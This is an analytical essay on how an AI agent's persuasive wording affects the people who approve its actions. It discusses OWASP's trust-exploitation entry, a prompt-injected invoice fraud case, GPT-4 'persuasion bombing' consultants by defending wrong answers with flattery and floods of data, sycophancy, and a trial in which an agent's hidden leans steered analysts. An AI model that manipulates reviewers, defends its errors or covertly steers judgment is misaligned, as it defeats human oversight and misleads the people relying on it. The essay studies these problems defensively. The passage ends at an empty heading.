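# Persuasive wording in AI agent output, and training users to resist it in high-stakes work

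## How an agent's wording can change an approval

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as running code or sending a payment. Organisations often require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, so that its mistakes can be caught before they take effect. The agent recommends an action and explains it, and the person decides whether it goes ahead. But that person may know the case only through the agent's own message, so persuasive wording can make them less likely to catch a wrong recommendation.

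Security guidance for agents advises designers to keep persuasive and emotional wording out of safety-critical work, train users to recognise manipulation, and remind them that the agent can be wrong. This advice is plausible and easy to give, but it depends on factual claims about how readers behave. Studies of consultants, analysts, doctors, employees and online participants provide evidence on whether those claims are true.

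In one hypothetical case, a finance department uses an agent to read suppliers' invoices and prepare transfers. An attacker gets a tampered invoice into the system, with the attacker's bank account number in place of the supplier's. The agent recommends paying at once and gives a convincing reason for the urgency. The finance manager accepts the reason and approves the payment without comparing the account number with the one on file, so the money goes to the attacker. SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, a reference page from a firm that runs security training labs, and OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a security non-profit's catalogue of threats, both use close versions of this case as illustrations.

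The OWASP version uses indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants text in a document, web page or email that an agent will later read, and the agent treats the text as an instruction instead of as material to process. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares the agent to a customer-service worker, who acts for an employer but keeps receiving information from outsiders that may be misleading. On that comparison, a company should limit what a successful lie can achieve rather than count on spotting every lie. The manager's approval is one such limit, but it failed here even though the manager could have checked by calling the supplier on a number already on file. The account number would have been false however the agent worded its request, but the wording could change how likely the manager was to make that call.

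When an agent's message persuades a manager to approve a bad payment, the payment system accurately records the time, amount, payee and approving manager, but it doesn't keep what the manager read beforehand unless somebody designed it to. SecureFlag describes the agent in such a case as a "bad influence" because the human performs the final, audited action, which makes the agent's part in it hard to detect later. The record of the action is complete but misleading about the cause. This differs from the untraceability in OWASP's catalogue, where an attacker exploits weak logging and a transaction is missing from the record or only partly recorded. An auditor who works from the manager's record will probably attribute the loss to human error, and the usual remedy of retraining the human doesn't change the agent's messages.

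### The OWASP entry on trust

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known among programmers for its ranked lists of security flaws in web software. OWASP says its generative AI project began with a Top 10 for applications built on large language models, the models behind chatbots, and later added an initiative on agents, which released the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. More than 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed, according to OWASP (2025), and the board that evaluated the list included representatives of the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Agreement among that many practitioners is good evidence that they recognise the risks, but it does not measure how much any given safeguard reduces them.

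The ninth entry, ASI09 (Human-Agent Trust Exploitation), starts from the premise that agents can sound confident, helpful and emotionally aware, so people come to trust them as they would a human expert. That trust can be exploited by an attacker or through careless design. SecureFlag, restating the entry, says the danger is greatest where users approve actions based on the agent's own explanation, because they accept a convincing reason instead of checking independently.

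SecureFlag also describes a coding assistant that suggests a "quick fix" command. The command looks professional and comes with a good explanation, so the user pastes it into a terminal, where it installs a backdoor or sends the source code to a stranger. The same page lists stolen passwords and the approved deletion of live company data as possible results.

An agent's wording can mislead a user even when no attacker is involved. In *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, Velida worked through the entry for his own health-tracking agent and judged unintentional over-trust the bigger risk for such a tool. He imagines the agent telling a user that a weight gain of 1.3 kg over three months was likely due to lower activity in February. The agent has found two series that moved together and supplied a cause, in the same measured tone it would use for a number it had just looked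 up. A filter that catches poisoned invoices would not catch this, because nobody has tampered with the data.

It is hard to say how often ASI09 happens outside illustrations. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario that launched the list, presents all ten entries as lived experience but attaches a named incident to only six. For ASI09 it names no incident and says in one sentence that polished explanations misled operators into approving harmful actions. *OWASP ASI09*, by PointGuard AI, a company that sells approval controls for agents, cites "invoice copilot fraud" and "weaponized explainability" as showing the entry in production, but these terms describe kinds of attack and don't identify any victims. The lack of named cases could mean that such cases are rare, or that they are common but recorded as ordinary approvals, as we would expect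 given the logging problem.

The entry lists nine mitigations, which Velida quotes one by one. Five of them work mainly through software and would help even if the user believed every word the agent produced:

- tamper-proof logs of user queries and agent actions;
- monitoring for exposed sensitive data and for risky actions over time;
- verifiable information about where each recommendation came from, with a block on actions that lack it;
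- a preview mode in which the agent cannot change anything;
- alerts when the agent departs from an approved sequence of steps, for instance by skipping a validation.

The entry's other four items require the person to do something. The first is explicit confirmation, in several steps if necessary, before a risky action. The second is a way to report suspicious behaviour, together with a plain summary of the risk. Velida specifies that the model should not generate this summary because it might rationalise its own errors. The third covers cues such as "low certainty" or "unverified source" that vary with the risk of the case, and training for the staff who oversee agents. The fourth, on human factors, includes the advice about persuasive language.

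Explicit confirmation is an awkward item in this list because it is the step that persuasive wording acts on. Adding more confirmations can make matters worse. OWASP's threat catalogue has an entry on overwhelming the human in the loop, in which an attacker floods reviewers with requests and artificial time pressure until they approve in a hurry. A separate entry covers human manipulation, but the remedies in its summary are all technical, such as monitoring the agent's behaviour, restricting its tools, limiting its ability to print links, and filtering its responses. They don't address the wording of honest messages or the training of users. So even within OWASP's documents, the human-factors advice is one approach among several.

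### Three claims inside the human-factors advice

SecureFlag condenses the human-factors item into two sentences: avoid persuasive or emotional language in safety-critical flows, and train users on manipulation patterns while reminding them that the agent can be wrong. The OWASP text that Velida quotes is looser. Under it, designers should avoid persuasive or emotionally manipulative language "where appropriate", and periodic reminders should cover manipulation patterns and the agent's limitations. Its training is meant to keep staff's familiarity with the interface and their perception of it consistent, with no mention of recognising manipulation. Unlike the OWASP text, SecureFlag's version makes three definite claims that an experiment could show to be false.

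To test the claim that persuasive wording adds risk, an experimenter would hold each recommendation fixed, vary only its wording, and count how many wrong recommendations people approve under each version. A rise in total approvals would not be enough to support the claim, because persuasive wording would be an improvement if it raised approval only of correct recommendations.

Another claim is that training helps, but "training" covers two different kinds of course, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other. Manipulation-awareness training teaches people to recognise and resist the tactics used to influence them. One form, inoculation, shows people a weakened example of a manipulative tactic, with an explanation, before they meet the real thing. AI literacy training teaches how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. Someone could complete either kind without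 learning what the other teaches. For example, a finance manager could learn to identify false urgency as a tactic without learning that an agent can follow instructions in the text of an invoice.

The remaining claim is that reminders help. A standing reminder is a notice, shown throughout use, that the AI may be wrong. Velida's agent shows a warning banner that the user cannot dismiss, though he concedes that people may scroll on and forget it in a long conversation. *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends showing reviewers the agent's confidence, any manipulation flag and similar past decisions beside each case. Unlike a standing reminder, which is the same on every recommendation, a manipulation flag appears only on some.

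### Persuasion, manipulation and framing

Persuasive and emotional wording are different things, and neither is always a fault, though the guidance treats them as a single fault. Persuasion is intentional influence through language, and it can include reasons the listener can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, for example through deception or emotional pressure. If an agent reports that a supplier changed banks in March and attaches the supplier's letter, the manager can check that reason with a phone call. If the agent instead falsely claims that deliveries will halt at noon unless the money is sent now, the invented deadline works by removing the time the manager would have used to make the call.

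Emotional wording works through feelings such as urgency, fear, guilt, flattery or warmth. In a mild example, Velida's health agent is instructed to prefer a plain step count against a target to congratulations on a great week. Such warmth deceives nobody, but he thinks it raises trust for no good reason. Urgency is harder to judge because some deadlines are real, and a reviewer who doesn't know about them will make worse decisions. A sensible rule against emotional wording can ask the agent to give a deadline's time and source without alarm, but not to conceal the deadline.

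Persuasion and manipulation both raise questions about aims. The attacker had an aim in the invoice case, but it is doubtful that anyone had one in the weight gain case. This difference hardly matters to a reviewer at the moment of decision, so it is useful to have a term that describes only the text. Persuasive framing is wording, selection or ordering of content that pushes the reader towards one choice. An agent's message with no adjectives or exclamation marks could pass any check of its tone, yet list four sound reasons to pay and omit that the account number changed last week. Advice that covers only "language" is likely to miss this kind of framing, which may well be the most dangerous kind in an approval because the reviewer cannot weigh a fact that is not on the screen.

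### Why fewer errors can cost more

People often use "trust" to mean several different things. We need to separate them to see what is missing from the obvious defense of persuasive wording, which is that if an agent is usually right, most of the extra approvals gained through persuasive wording will be deserved.

Reliance is how often a person follows the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong. A common explanation for overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this bias. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice. Trusting all advice a little less does not improve it.

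In this invented example, persuasive wording improves a reviewer's overall accuracy but leads them to approve more wrong recommendations. An agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong. With neutral wording, the reviewer approves 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, making 45 wrongful refusals and 60 wrongful approvals, or 105 errors. With persuasive wording, the reviewer approves 99% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, making 9 wrongful refusals and 90 wrongful approvals, or 99 errors. Accuracy rises from 89.5% to 90.1%, so a company that compared the two versions only on accuracy would choose the persuasive one.

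High-stakes work is work in which approving a wrong action does far more harm than refusing or delaying a right one. Paying a false invoice, for example, loses the whole sum, while refusing a genuine one leads only to a phone call and a day's delay. Suppose each wrongful refusal counts as 1 unit of harm and each wrongful approval as 50. Neutral wording, with 45 wrongful refusals and 60 wrongful approvals, then results in 45 + (60 × 50) = 3,045 units. Persuasive wording, with 9 wrongful refusals and 90 wrongful approvals, results in 9 + (90 × 50) = 4,509 units, which is nearly half as much again despite fewer errors.

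The ratio of 50 is arbitrary, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Persuasive wording prevents 36 wrongful refusals but adds 30 wrongful approvals, so it does net harm whenever a wrongful approval is more than 1.2 times (36 ÷ 30) as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Hardly any payment, deletion or change of access rights has a ratio that low.

What the conclusion does depend on is how often the agent errs. In general, if a share *p* of recommendations is right, and persuasive wording raises approval of right ones by *a* and of wrong ones by *b*, it does net harm when

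*r* > (*p* × *a*) / ((1 − *p*) × *b*).

With the figures above, the threshold is (0.9 × 0.04) / (0.1 × 0.30) = 1.2. If the agent is right 99% of the time and the reviewer's approval rates stay the same, the threshold rises to 13.2. At 99.9% it is about 133, so persuasive wording would be the better choice at a cost ratio of 50. The argument for persuasion therefore has some merit, since a reviewer's needless refusals can be the larger expense when a very reliable agent does work of moderate stakes. But it is risky to rely on this argument, because the reviewer's approval rates may change as errors become rarer, and because an attacker chooses which cases go wrong. An agent's record on honest invoices is a poor guide to how often it will be right on altered ones, which tend to be the invoices most worth altering.

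The same arithmetic applies to the remedies. Suppose a warning makes the reviewer more cautious about everything, so approvals fall to 92% for right recommendations and 50% for wrong ones. Suppose another measure keeps approvals at 95% for right recommendations and cuts them to 40% for wrong ones.

| Situation | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Total errors | Cost at 50 to 1 |
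|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 95% | 60% | 45 | 60 | 105 | 3,045 |
| Persuasive wording | 99% | 90% | 9 | 90 | 99 | 4,509 |
| Neutral wording, more suspicious reviewer | 92% | 50% | 72 | 50 | 122 | 2,572 |
| Neutral wording, more discriminating reviewer | 95% | 40% | 45 | 40 | 85 | 2,045 |

Signal detection theory, the standard statistical treatment of yes-or-no judgments, measures discrimination as *d′*, the distance between the two approval rates after each is converted to a position on the normal curve. With neutral wording, the reviewer's *d′* is about 1.4. The suspicious reviewer's is also about 1.4, because that reviewer has raised the threshold for approval without getting better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The discriminating reviewer's is 1.9. With persuasive wording, *d′* falls to about 1.0, so in this example persuasion makes right and wrong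 recommendations harder to tell apart, as well as lowering the threshold for approval.

On these figures, suspicion has some value. The suspicious reviewer makes more errors than anyone else in the table but still does less harm overall than the reviewer who reads neutral messages in the ordinary way. Suspicion leads to ten fewer bad approvals and 27 more wrong refusals, which is a net benefit if a bad approval is more than 2.7 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. But suspicion also delays good work, and the delays grow with the number of right recommendations the agent makes. Better discrimination between right and wrong recommendations prevents bad approvals without those delays. Evaluating a course or a notice therefore requires results for both right and wrong recommendations. If a study presents only wrong advice, its results can't show whether readers became more discerning or just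 more suspicious. A standing reminder is identical on every recommendation, so it gives no information about which ones are wrong, and it can improve discrimination only if it prompts the reader to check something.

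## Consultants who questioned GPT-4's answers

Reviewers who doubt an AI's recommendation often ask it to explain or check itself before they decide. Randazzo, Joshi, Kellogg, Lifshitz-Assaf, Dell'Acqua and Lakhani studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who did this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In their paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, and a February 2026 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, they report that GPT-4 responded to challenges with more arguments for its original conclusion, even when that conclusion was wrong, a pattern they call "persuasion bombing".

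### The task and the number of consultants

The consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment, according to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The exercise matches one in a larger experiment with BCG staff in May and June 2023. In that version, the company had three brands, for men, women and children. Each consultant had interviews with company insiders, a spreadsheet of financial data and up to an hour to write the chief executive a note of 500 to 750 words. The researchers chose a problem they expected to be beyond GPT-4, and graders marked each recommendation right or wrong. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) dates the working paper on the larger experiment to September 2023, so the persuasion findings reached most managers well over two years after the conversations.

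Accounts of the persuasion study give different numbers of consultants. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in the Harvard Business Review article *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who attempted to validate GPT-4's output, so most likely 244 people used GPT-4 on the task and 72 of them questioned its answers. The prompt count supports this reading. 4,339 prompts is about 18 each for 244 people, but about 60 each for 72 people, or one a minute for the whole hour, which would have left no time to read the interviews or write the note.

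On that reading, about 70% of the consultants never questioned GPT-4 in the chat, on a problem the researchers had picked because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Some may have checked its figures against the spreadsheet, which a chat log wouldn't show. But consultants who checked nothing may be a bigger problem for human review than GPT-4's persuasive replies to challenges, which can only affect people who challenge it.

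### How GPT-4 replied to a challenge

The consultants tested GPT-4's answers by checking facts, exposing flaws and pushing back, according to Ferrazzi and Smith's *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*. On this task, that could mean querying a revenue figure, pointing out that two parts of the analysis conflicted, or arguing for a different brand. Many also asked for clarification or justification. The researchers coded GPT-4's replies into 14 persuasive tactics and grouped these under Aristotle's appeals to credibility, logic and emotion.

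According to Walsh, GPT-4 kept the same conclusion when a consultant persisted, but its replies changed. At first it gave more statistics and information to support the conclusion. If the consultant kept pushing, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency. After still more questions, they combined claims of credibility, restated logic and friendliness towards the user.

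Replies that appealed to credibility made GPT-4 look like a careful analyst. It apologised for errors while treating them as minor, or set out its calculations at length. Sometimes it blamed the consultant, as in "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data". Its appeals to emotion were mild. It echoed the consultants' language, told them "You are correct in your assessment", and wrote "we" as though they were partners.

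The appeals to logic took up the most space. GPT-4 compared brands, cited precise-looking figures and reorganised its analysis in ways that favoured its original answer. Much of this material was unrequested, and a consultant who had doubted one number now had many more to check in what remained of the hour. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a flood of data and analyses that could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

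The evidence that GPT-4 produced more argument when consultants challenged it is stronger than the evidence that the argument escalated through fixed stages. Walsh counts apologies as emotional when describing the stages but as appeals to credibility when describing the tactics. Ferrazzi and Smith give a different order, with credibility first, then logic, then emotion. The study may also have included few long disputes. Skills4Good AI's *is ai persuasion bombing you*, a newsletter from a company that sells courses on checking AI output, reports 132 validation attempts. If all 72 consultants made at least one, at most 30 could have made three or more (30 × 3 + 42 × 1 = 132).

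### Asking the agent whether it is sure

The finance manager in the invoice case might well ask the agent whether the account number is right. The agent took the number from an altered invoice, so it can reply that the number matches the invoice, the amount matches the purchase order and the supplier is a regular one. All of this may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether somebody changed the number. The manager now has three more reasons to pay and thinks the number has been checked.

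Ferrazzi and Smith argue that review inside the same conversation is no longer fully independent, because the system under review also influences how the reviewer judges it. This is the study's most useful lesson for people who approve an agent's actions, and it holds even if GPT-4 isn't especially persuasive. A brief, dull reply from the agent would have given the manager just as little information about the account number. The researchers' advice to verify answers outside the chat is therefore better supported than their advice to ask for neutral replies and train staff to recognise the tactics, because both of those measures assume that the wording causes the harm.

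Lifshitz-Assaf told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". That claim is too broad, because the study covers only one way of checking, which is questioning the model. A manager who phones a supplier to check an agent's output is also a human in the loop, and the agent's replies can't change what the supplier says.

Approving an agent's action also differs from the consultants' work in two ways. The consultants had the spreadsheet and the interviews, and some still asked GPT-4 to check its own answers. A person approving an agent's action often has only the agent's message, so they are more tempted to ask the agent. But many approval screens offer two buttons and no way to reply. Any persuasion then has to be in the first message, and the consultants' experience of challenging an answer is not much of a guide.

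### Whether the replies changed decisions

The logs record what GPT-4 wrote after a challenge, but they can't show what a consultant would have recommended if it had replied differently. Randazzo told Walsh that the human ends up persuaded, or "simply beaten down enough", to accept the output. This is a plausible account of some conversations, but the study described GPT-4's tactics and did not measure how much they changed final decisions. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign whether GPT-4 responds to a challenge with many arguments or a short neutral answer, then compare what people finally choose. The larger BCG experiment randomised access to GPT-4, so it can show the overall effect of having GPT-4 but not how much of that effect came from its replies to challenges.

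The claim that GPT-4 defended its answers more strongly the more people challenged them has a similar problem. A consultant whose first challenge produced a satisfactory correction had no reason to make another. Long disputes would therefore be mostly those in which GPT-4 had not corrected its answer, so repeated challenges would be correlated with stronger defenses even if they didn't cause them. Skills4Good AI reports that the pattern held in all 132 attempts. If no challenge ever led to a correction, this explanation fails, but a course seller's newsletter is not enough evidence for such a sweeping result.

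Some of the pattern is also unsurprising, because GPT-4 is following the request when it justifies an answer for a consultant who asked it to. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, similarly objects that a business student might defend an answer against a professor and wouldn't expect that defence to be called "persuasion bombing". He also doubts that the task had a correct answer. Graders in the larger experiment agreed more than 95% of the time on which recommendations were correct, but that shows only that the answer key was easy to apply. If the key was wrong, some of GPT-4's defences of its answers were justified.

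### When a defence is worth something

A long justification can count as persuasion even when it is entirely true. This is not necessarily a fault, because persuasion leaves people free to inspect and reject the reasons, as Simon (2026) also notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. It becomes a problem when a justification contains more reasons than the reader has time to inspect.

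There is good evidence that the quantity of information affects persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and the researchers traced the advantage to how quickly they could deploy large amounts of information. The AI kept its lead even after the experts had practised against it. The coached experts drew level only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes election experiments in which chatbots instructed not to use facts were far less persuasive than the others. Factual claims didn't have to be true to persuade, although most of those that researchers checked were.

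These experiments dealt mainly with political opinions and charitable donations, where there is no right answer. But they suggest that the amount of analysis in GPT-4's replies was probably more persuasive than anything else in them, including the flattery. A ban on emotional language would not reduce the amount of analysis.

When an AI stands by a challenged answer, a reviewer should become more confident in that answer only if the AI stands by right answers more often than wrong ones. In this invented example, an AI is right 60% of the time, and when challenged it keeps 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If it keeps an answer, the reviewer's confidence should rise only from 60% to 64%, since (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80) = 0.64. If it kept only 40% of its wrong answers, confidence should rise to 78%. Downes's student is worth listening to if that student gives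 up bad answers when somebody finds the flaw. To learn whether GPT-4 did so, researchers would have to challenge many right answers as well as wrong ones, and a problem chosen to defeat GPT-4 is unlikely to yield many right ones.

An apology followed by the same answer also needs careful interpretation. Suppose GPT-4 recommends the children's brand because its revenue grew by 8%, against 5% for the women's brand, and a consultant finds that the 8% should be 7%. GPT-4 would be right to apologise and keep its recommendation. If the figure should be 3%, the same apology would hide GPT-4's failure to change its recommendation. The wording is the same in both cases, so a coder has to redo the analysis before counting either one as a tactic. GPT-4's remark about missing financial data may not be a tactic either. If the consultant really hadn't supplied the spreadsheet, the remark was accurate,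 and it was also a warning that any figures GPT-4 had already given came from somewhere else.

### Later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the consultant study with a newer model, so its result is best read as a finding about GPT-4 in 2023. The nearest later evidence is a University of Arizona experiment published in *Scientific Reports* and summarised by Inc. Russia. The researchers put 100 false statements to seven models in long conversations. They later showed each model the replies in which it had endorsed a false statement and asked it to reconsider. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected every error. Llama-3-70B corrected 96% of its errors and GPT-3.5 only 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four errors, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from so few.

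This is nearly the opposite of what the consultants experienced, and it shows that a model asked to reconsider doesn't always defend what it said. But withdrawing a statement such as "cheese is green" is much easier than rebuilding a business recommendation after one of its figures turns out to be wrong. The false statements also came from the user. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

In the same experiment, models also gave in when they should have held their position. GPT-3.5 agreed with 3 of the 100 false statements at the start and with 18 by the fiftieth repetition. When the researchers argued for the statements instead of just repeating them, DeepSeek-R1's agreement rate rose from 1% to 22.2%, though some of its replies were sarcastic and hard to classify. Ferrazzi and Smith connect the consultant study to this tendency, known as sycophancy, and cite research by the AI company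 Anthropic in which assistants favoured answers that matched the user's views over more truthful ones. GPT-4 may have shown both faults with the consultants, since its replies agreed with them in tone but kept the same conclusion.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) studies both robustness and adaptability, which an agent needs if people question it before approving its actions. If the finance manager wrongly objects to a genuine account number and the agent agrees, a correct payment won't go through. The manager will probably take the agreement as confirmation, although the agent might have agreed with any objection.

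## Analysts whose coding agent argued for one side

The consultant study recorded what GPT-4 argued, but not whether its arguments changed anyone's recommendation. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured such an effect in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the agent they tested. They flipped a coin to decide which side the agent would take, and professional analysts chose that side in 86% of the analytical decisions. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

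### Four choices on the way to a recommendation

In a study described in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with cause and effect, each spent about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. They had data on a fictitious farming cooperative, some of whose members had enrolled in an advisory programme. They had to estimate how much the programme raised productivity, then recommend whether the cooperative should roll it out or discontinue it.

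*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis, taken from the researchers' diagram. An analyst could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. To compare enrolled farms with the others, the analyst could adjust for known differences between them or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. The estimate could cover the cooperative's whole membership or only the enrolled farms. It could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

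A competent analyst could defend either option in each pair, because the two suit slightly different questions. Yield per hectare measures what the land produces, and yield per unit of cost measures what the farmer gets for the money. The choice can change the recommendation. Suppose the programme's advice raises yield per hectare by 5% and costs per hectare by 4%. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 1% (1.05 / 1.04 ≈ 1.01). Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the analysts used a threshold of 3–4% for the productivity gain, so yield per hectare would favour rolling the programme out and yield per unit of cost would favour ending it.

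For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers call this preference the agent's lean. One analyst's agent might favour yield per hectare and the whole membership, while another's favoured yield per hectare and the enrolled farms. The researchers put the leans in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the analyst could not see. They told the agent to argue honestly for its option, without distorting the data, and to switch if the data clearly contradicted that option. They did not tell participants about the leans, and according to KIberblick nobody suspected them.

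The coin flip is needed because an analyst can agree with an agent without being influenced by it. If most textbooks recommend difference-in-differences, an analyst who has read them may choose it whatever the agent writes, and an agent trained on the same books may recommend it too. When a coin decides the agent's side, that side doesn't depend on the textbooks or the analyst. Analysts whose agents favoured one option then differ only by chance from those whose agents favoured the other, so a large difference in their choices must be caused by the agents' lean.

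### From 86% agreement to 72 points

Herdagdelen and colleagues report that analysts followed their agent's lean 86% of the time and that the lean had an effect of 72 percentage points. Both figures describe the same result. Suppose 86% of analysts chose yield per hectare when their agent favoured it, and 14% chose it when their agent favoured yield per unit of cost. Then 86% of each group followed the agent, and reversing the lean changed the share who chose yield per hectare by 86 − 14 = 72 points.

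With groups of equal size, the agent's effect in percentage points is twice the agreement rate minus 100, even if one option is more popular than the other. If 96% chose yield per hectare when the agent favoured it and 24% chose it when the agent didn't, then 96% of one group and 76% of the other followed their agent. The average agreement rate is still 86%, and the gap between 96% and 24% is still 72 points. An agent with no influence would get 50% agreement, because the coin would put it on the analyst's preferred side half the time.

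The 72 points measure influence better than the 86% does, because the 86% includes analysts who would have chosen the agent's option anyway. If nobody chose an option out of opposition to the agent, the agent's lean determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever side the agent took. The coin toss put the agent on that side half the time, which adds 14 points of agreement by chance.

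Obozrevatel gives the agreement rate for each decision. The effects in the last column come from the same formula and are approximate.

| Decision | Options | Followed the agent | Effect of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | By production, or every farm equally | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | Adjustment for known differences, or difference-in-differences | 82% | 64 points |
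| Farms covered | Whole membership, or enrolled farms only | 81% | 62 points |

These results are little evidence that expertise made the analysts less likely to follow the agent. The participants knew the statistical method but were new to farming. They followed the agent most often on how to measure a farm's productivity (92%), but almost as often on weighting (81%), which is a statistical question. With 50 analysts, that difference is only five or six people.

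### Analysts who already had a view

In 77% of the decisions, the agent took a side before the analyst had. In the consultant study, by contrast, GPT-4 gave its extra arguments in reply to challenges. The researchers think many of the analysts probably had no opinion yet. An analyst without an opinion who follows the agent doesn't abandon a judgment, but may miss the chance to form one alone.

Analysts who had already stated a preference are a harder test of the agent's influence. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent opposed their preference and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The comparison is fair because the coin flip determined whether the agent agreed with them, even though the researchers didn't control who stated a view early. The 6% shows how often people changed their minds for other reasons. The researchers estimate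 the difference at 53 points. If 23% of some 200 decisions began with the analyst's view, each percentage is based on only about two dozen decisions, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the effect is clearly large.

KIberblick advises readers to write down which way they lean before they prompt an agent. The trial gives this advice modest support. Analysts who stated a view first ended up on the agent's side 94% of the time when it agreed with them and 60% of the time when it disagreed. If it agreed with about half of the stated views, these analysts sided with it about 77% of the time. The rest must then have done so about 89% of the time, since the overall rate was 86%. But people who state a view early may know or care more about the question, and most of them still gave way when the agent disagreed.

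### A weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent also favoured one side in the final recommendation, where its direct influence was much smaller. When it favoured rolling the programme out, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the opposite. The main estimate, which adjusts for some participant characteristics, is a difference of 17 points, with *p* = 0.069. Without the adjustment, *p* is 0.037, and both tests are one-tailed, according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*. One-tailed tests count only effects in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the values to about 0.14 and 0.07, both above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

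This is weak evidence either way about whether the agent directly changed the recommendation, because a trial of 50 people will often miss an effect of 17 points. The researchers also estimated that the lean made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own numbers, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on (*p* = 0.110). They registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, which hardly matters for an effect of 72 points but is a reason for extra caution about results this close to the significance threshold.

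When analysts made the recommendation, they had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for argument. But the agent had already influenced the estimate. The agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and it covers at most 50 recommendations, so the 82% could be off by a fair amount. Still, the earlier decisions can clearly affect the recommendation, since the choice of measure alone can move an estimate across the threshold.

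This matters a great deal for people who approve an agent's actions, because approval usually comes at the end. In another invented case, an agent proposes to delete 40,000 inactive customer accounts. The manager confirms that the count is correct and that a backup exists, then approves. Earlier in the task, the agent had defined "inactive" as no login for a year. If it had used no purchase for three years, the list would have had 15,000 accounts. The manager considered the deletion carefully but never decided what "inactive" should mean. KIberblick warns software teams that a review that looks only for errors will miss such a choice, because it isn't an error.

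### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify those decisions, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The paper describes the 15% only as mentioning the agent, so the share who credited it with an argument may be lower, although Mediafax and TecnoAndroid report that all of the 15% acknowledged that their arguments came from the AI.

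Analysts who didn't mention the agent weren't necessarily denying its influence. People asked to justify a choice normally give reasons, and few say who suggested them. Some of the repeated arguments were probably also standard ones that any trained analyst could make, such as that yield per hectare ignores costs. Near-verbatim repetition is harder to explain this way.

In the trial, about 52% of those who answered the closing survey rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Some of them may have been largely right, because the agent had the least direct influence on that part of the work. More worryingly, Obozrevatel reports that the agent influenced these people about as much as it influenced those who gave it the leading role. Analysts who followed the agent's lean every time were also as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. An organisation therefore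 couldn't tell from analysts' sense of ownership or confidence which of them had relied on the agent. Turner, a data scientist, similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

Experts had trouble reporting influences on their judgment long before AI agents. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed property listings with altered prices to undergraduates and to estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience. The prices affected both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and cited the property's features and the neighbourhood. Requarth distinguishes between noticing that a suggestion is wrong and noticing that your view of the whole problem has shifted. Expertise mainly helps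 with the first, and the analysts in the trial were not given a wrong suggestion.

This makes the gap in approval records harder to fill. An auditor can ask a manager why they approved a transfer, but a manager who behaves like these analysts will sincerely give the agent's reasons as their own. A saved copy of the agent's messages would be better evidence than the manager's account.

### What training could have caught

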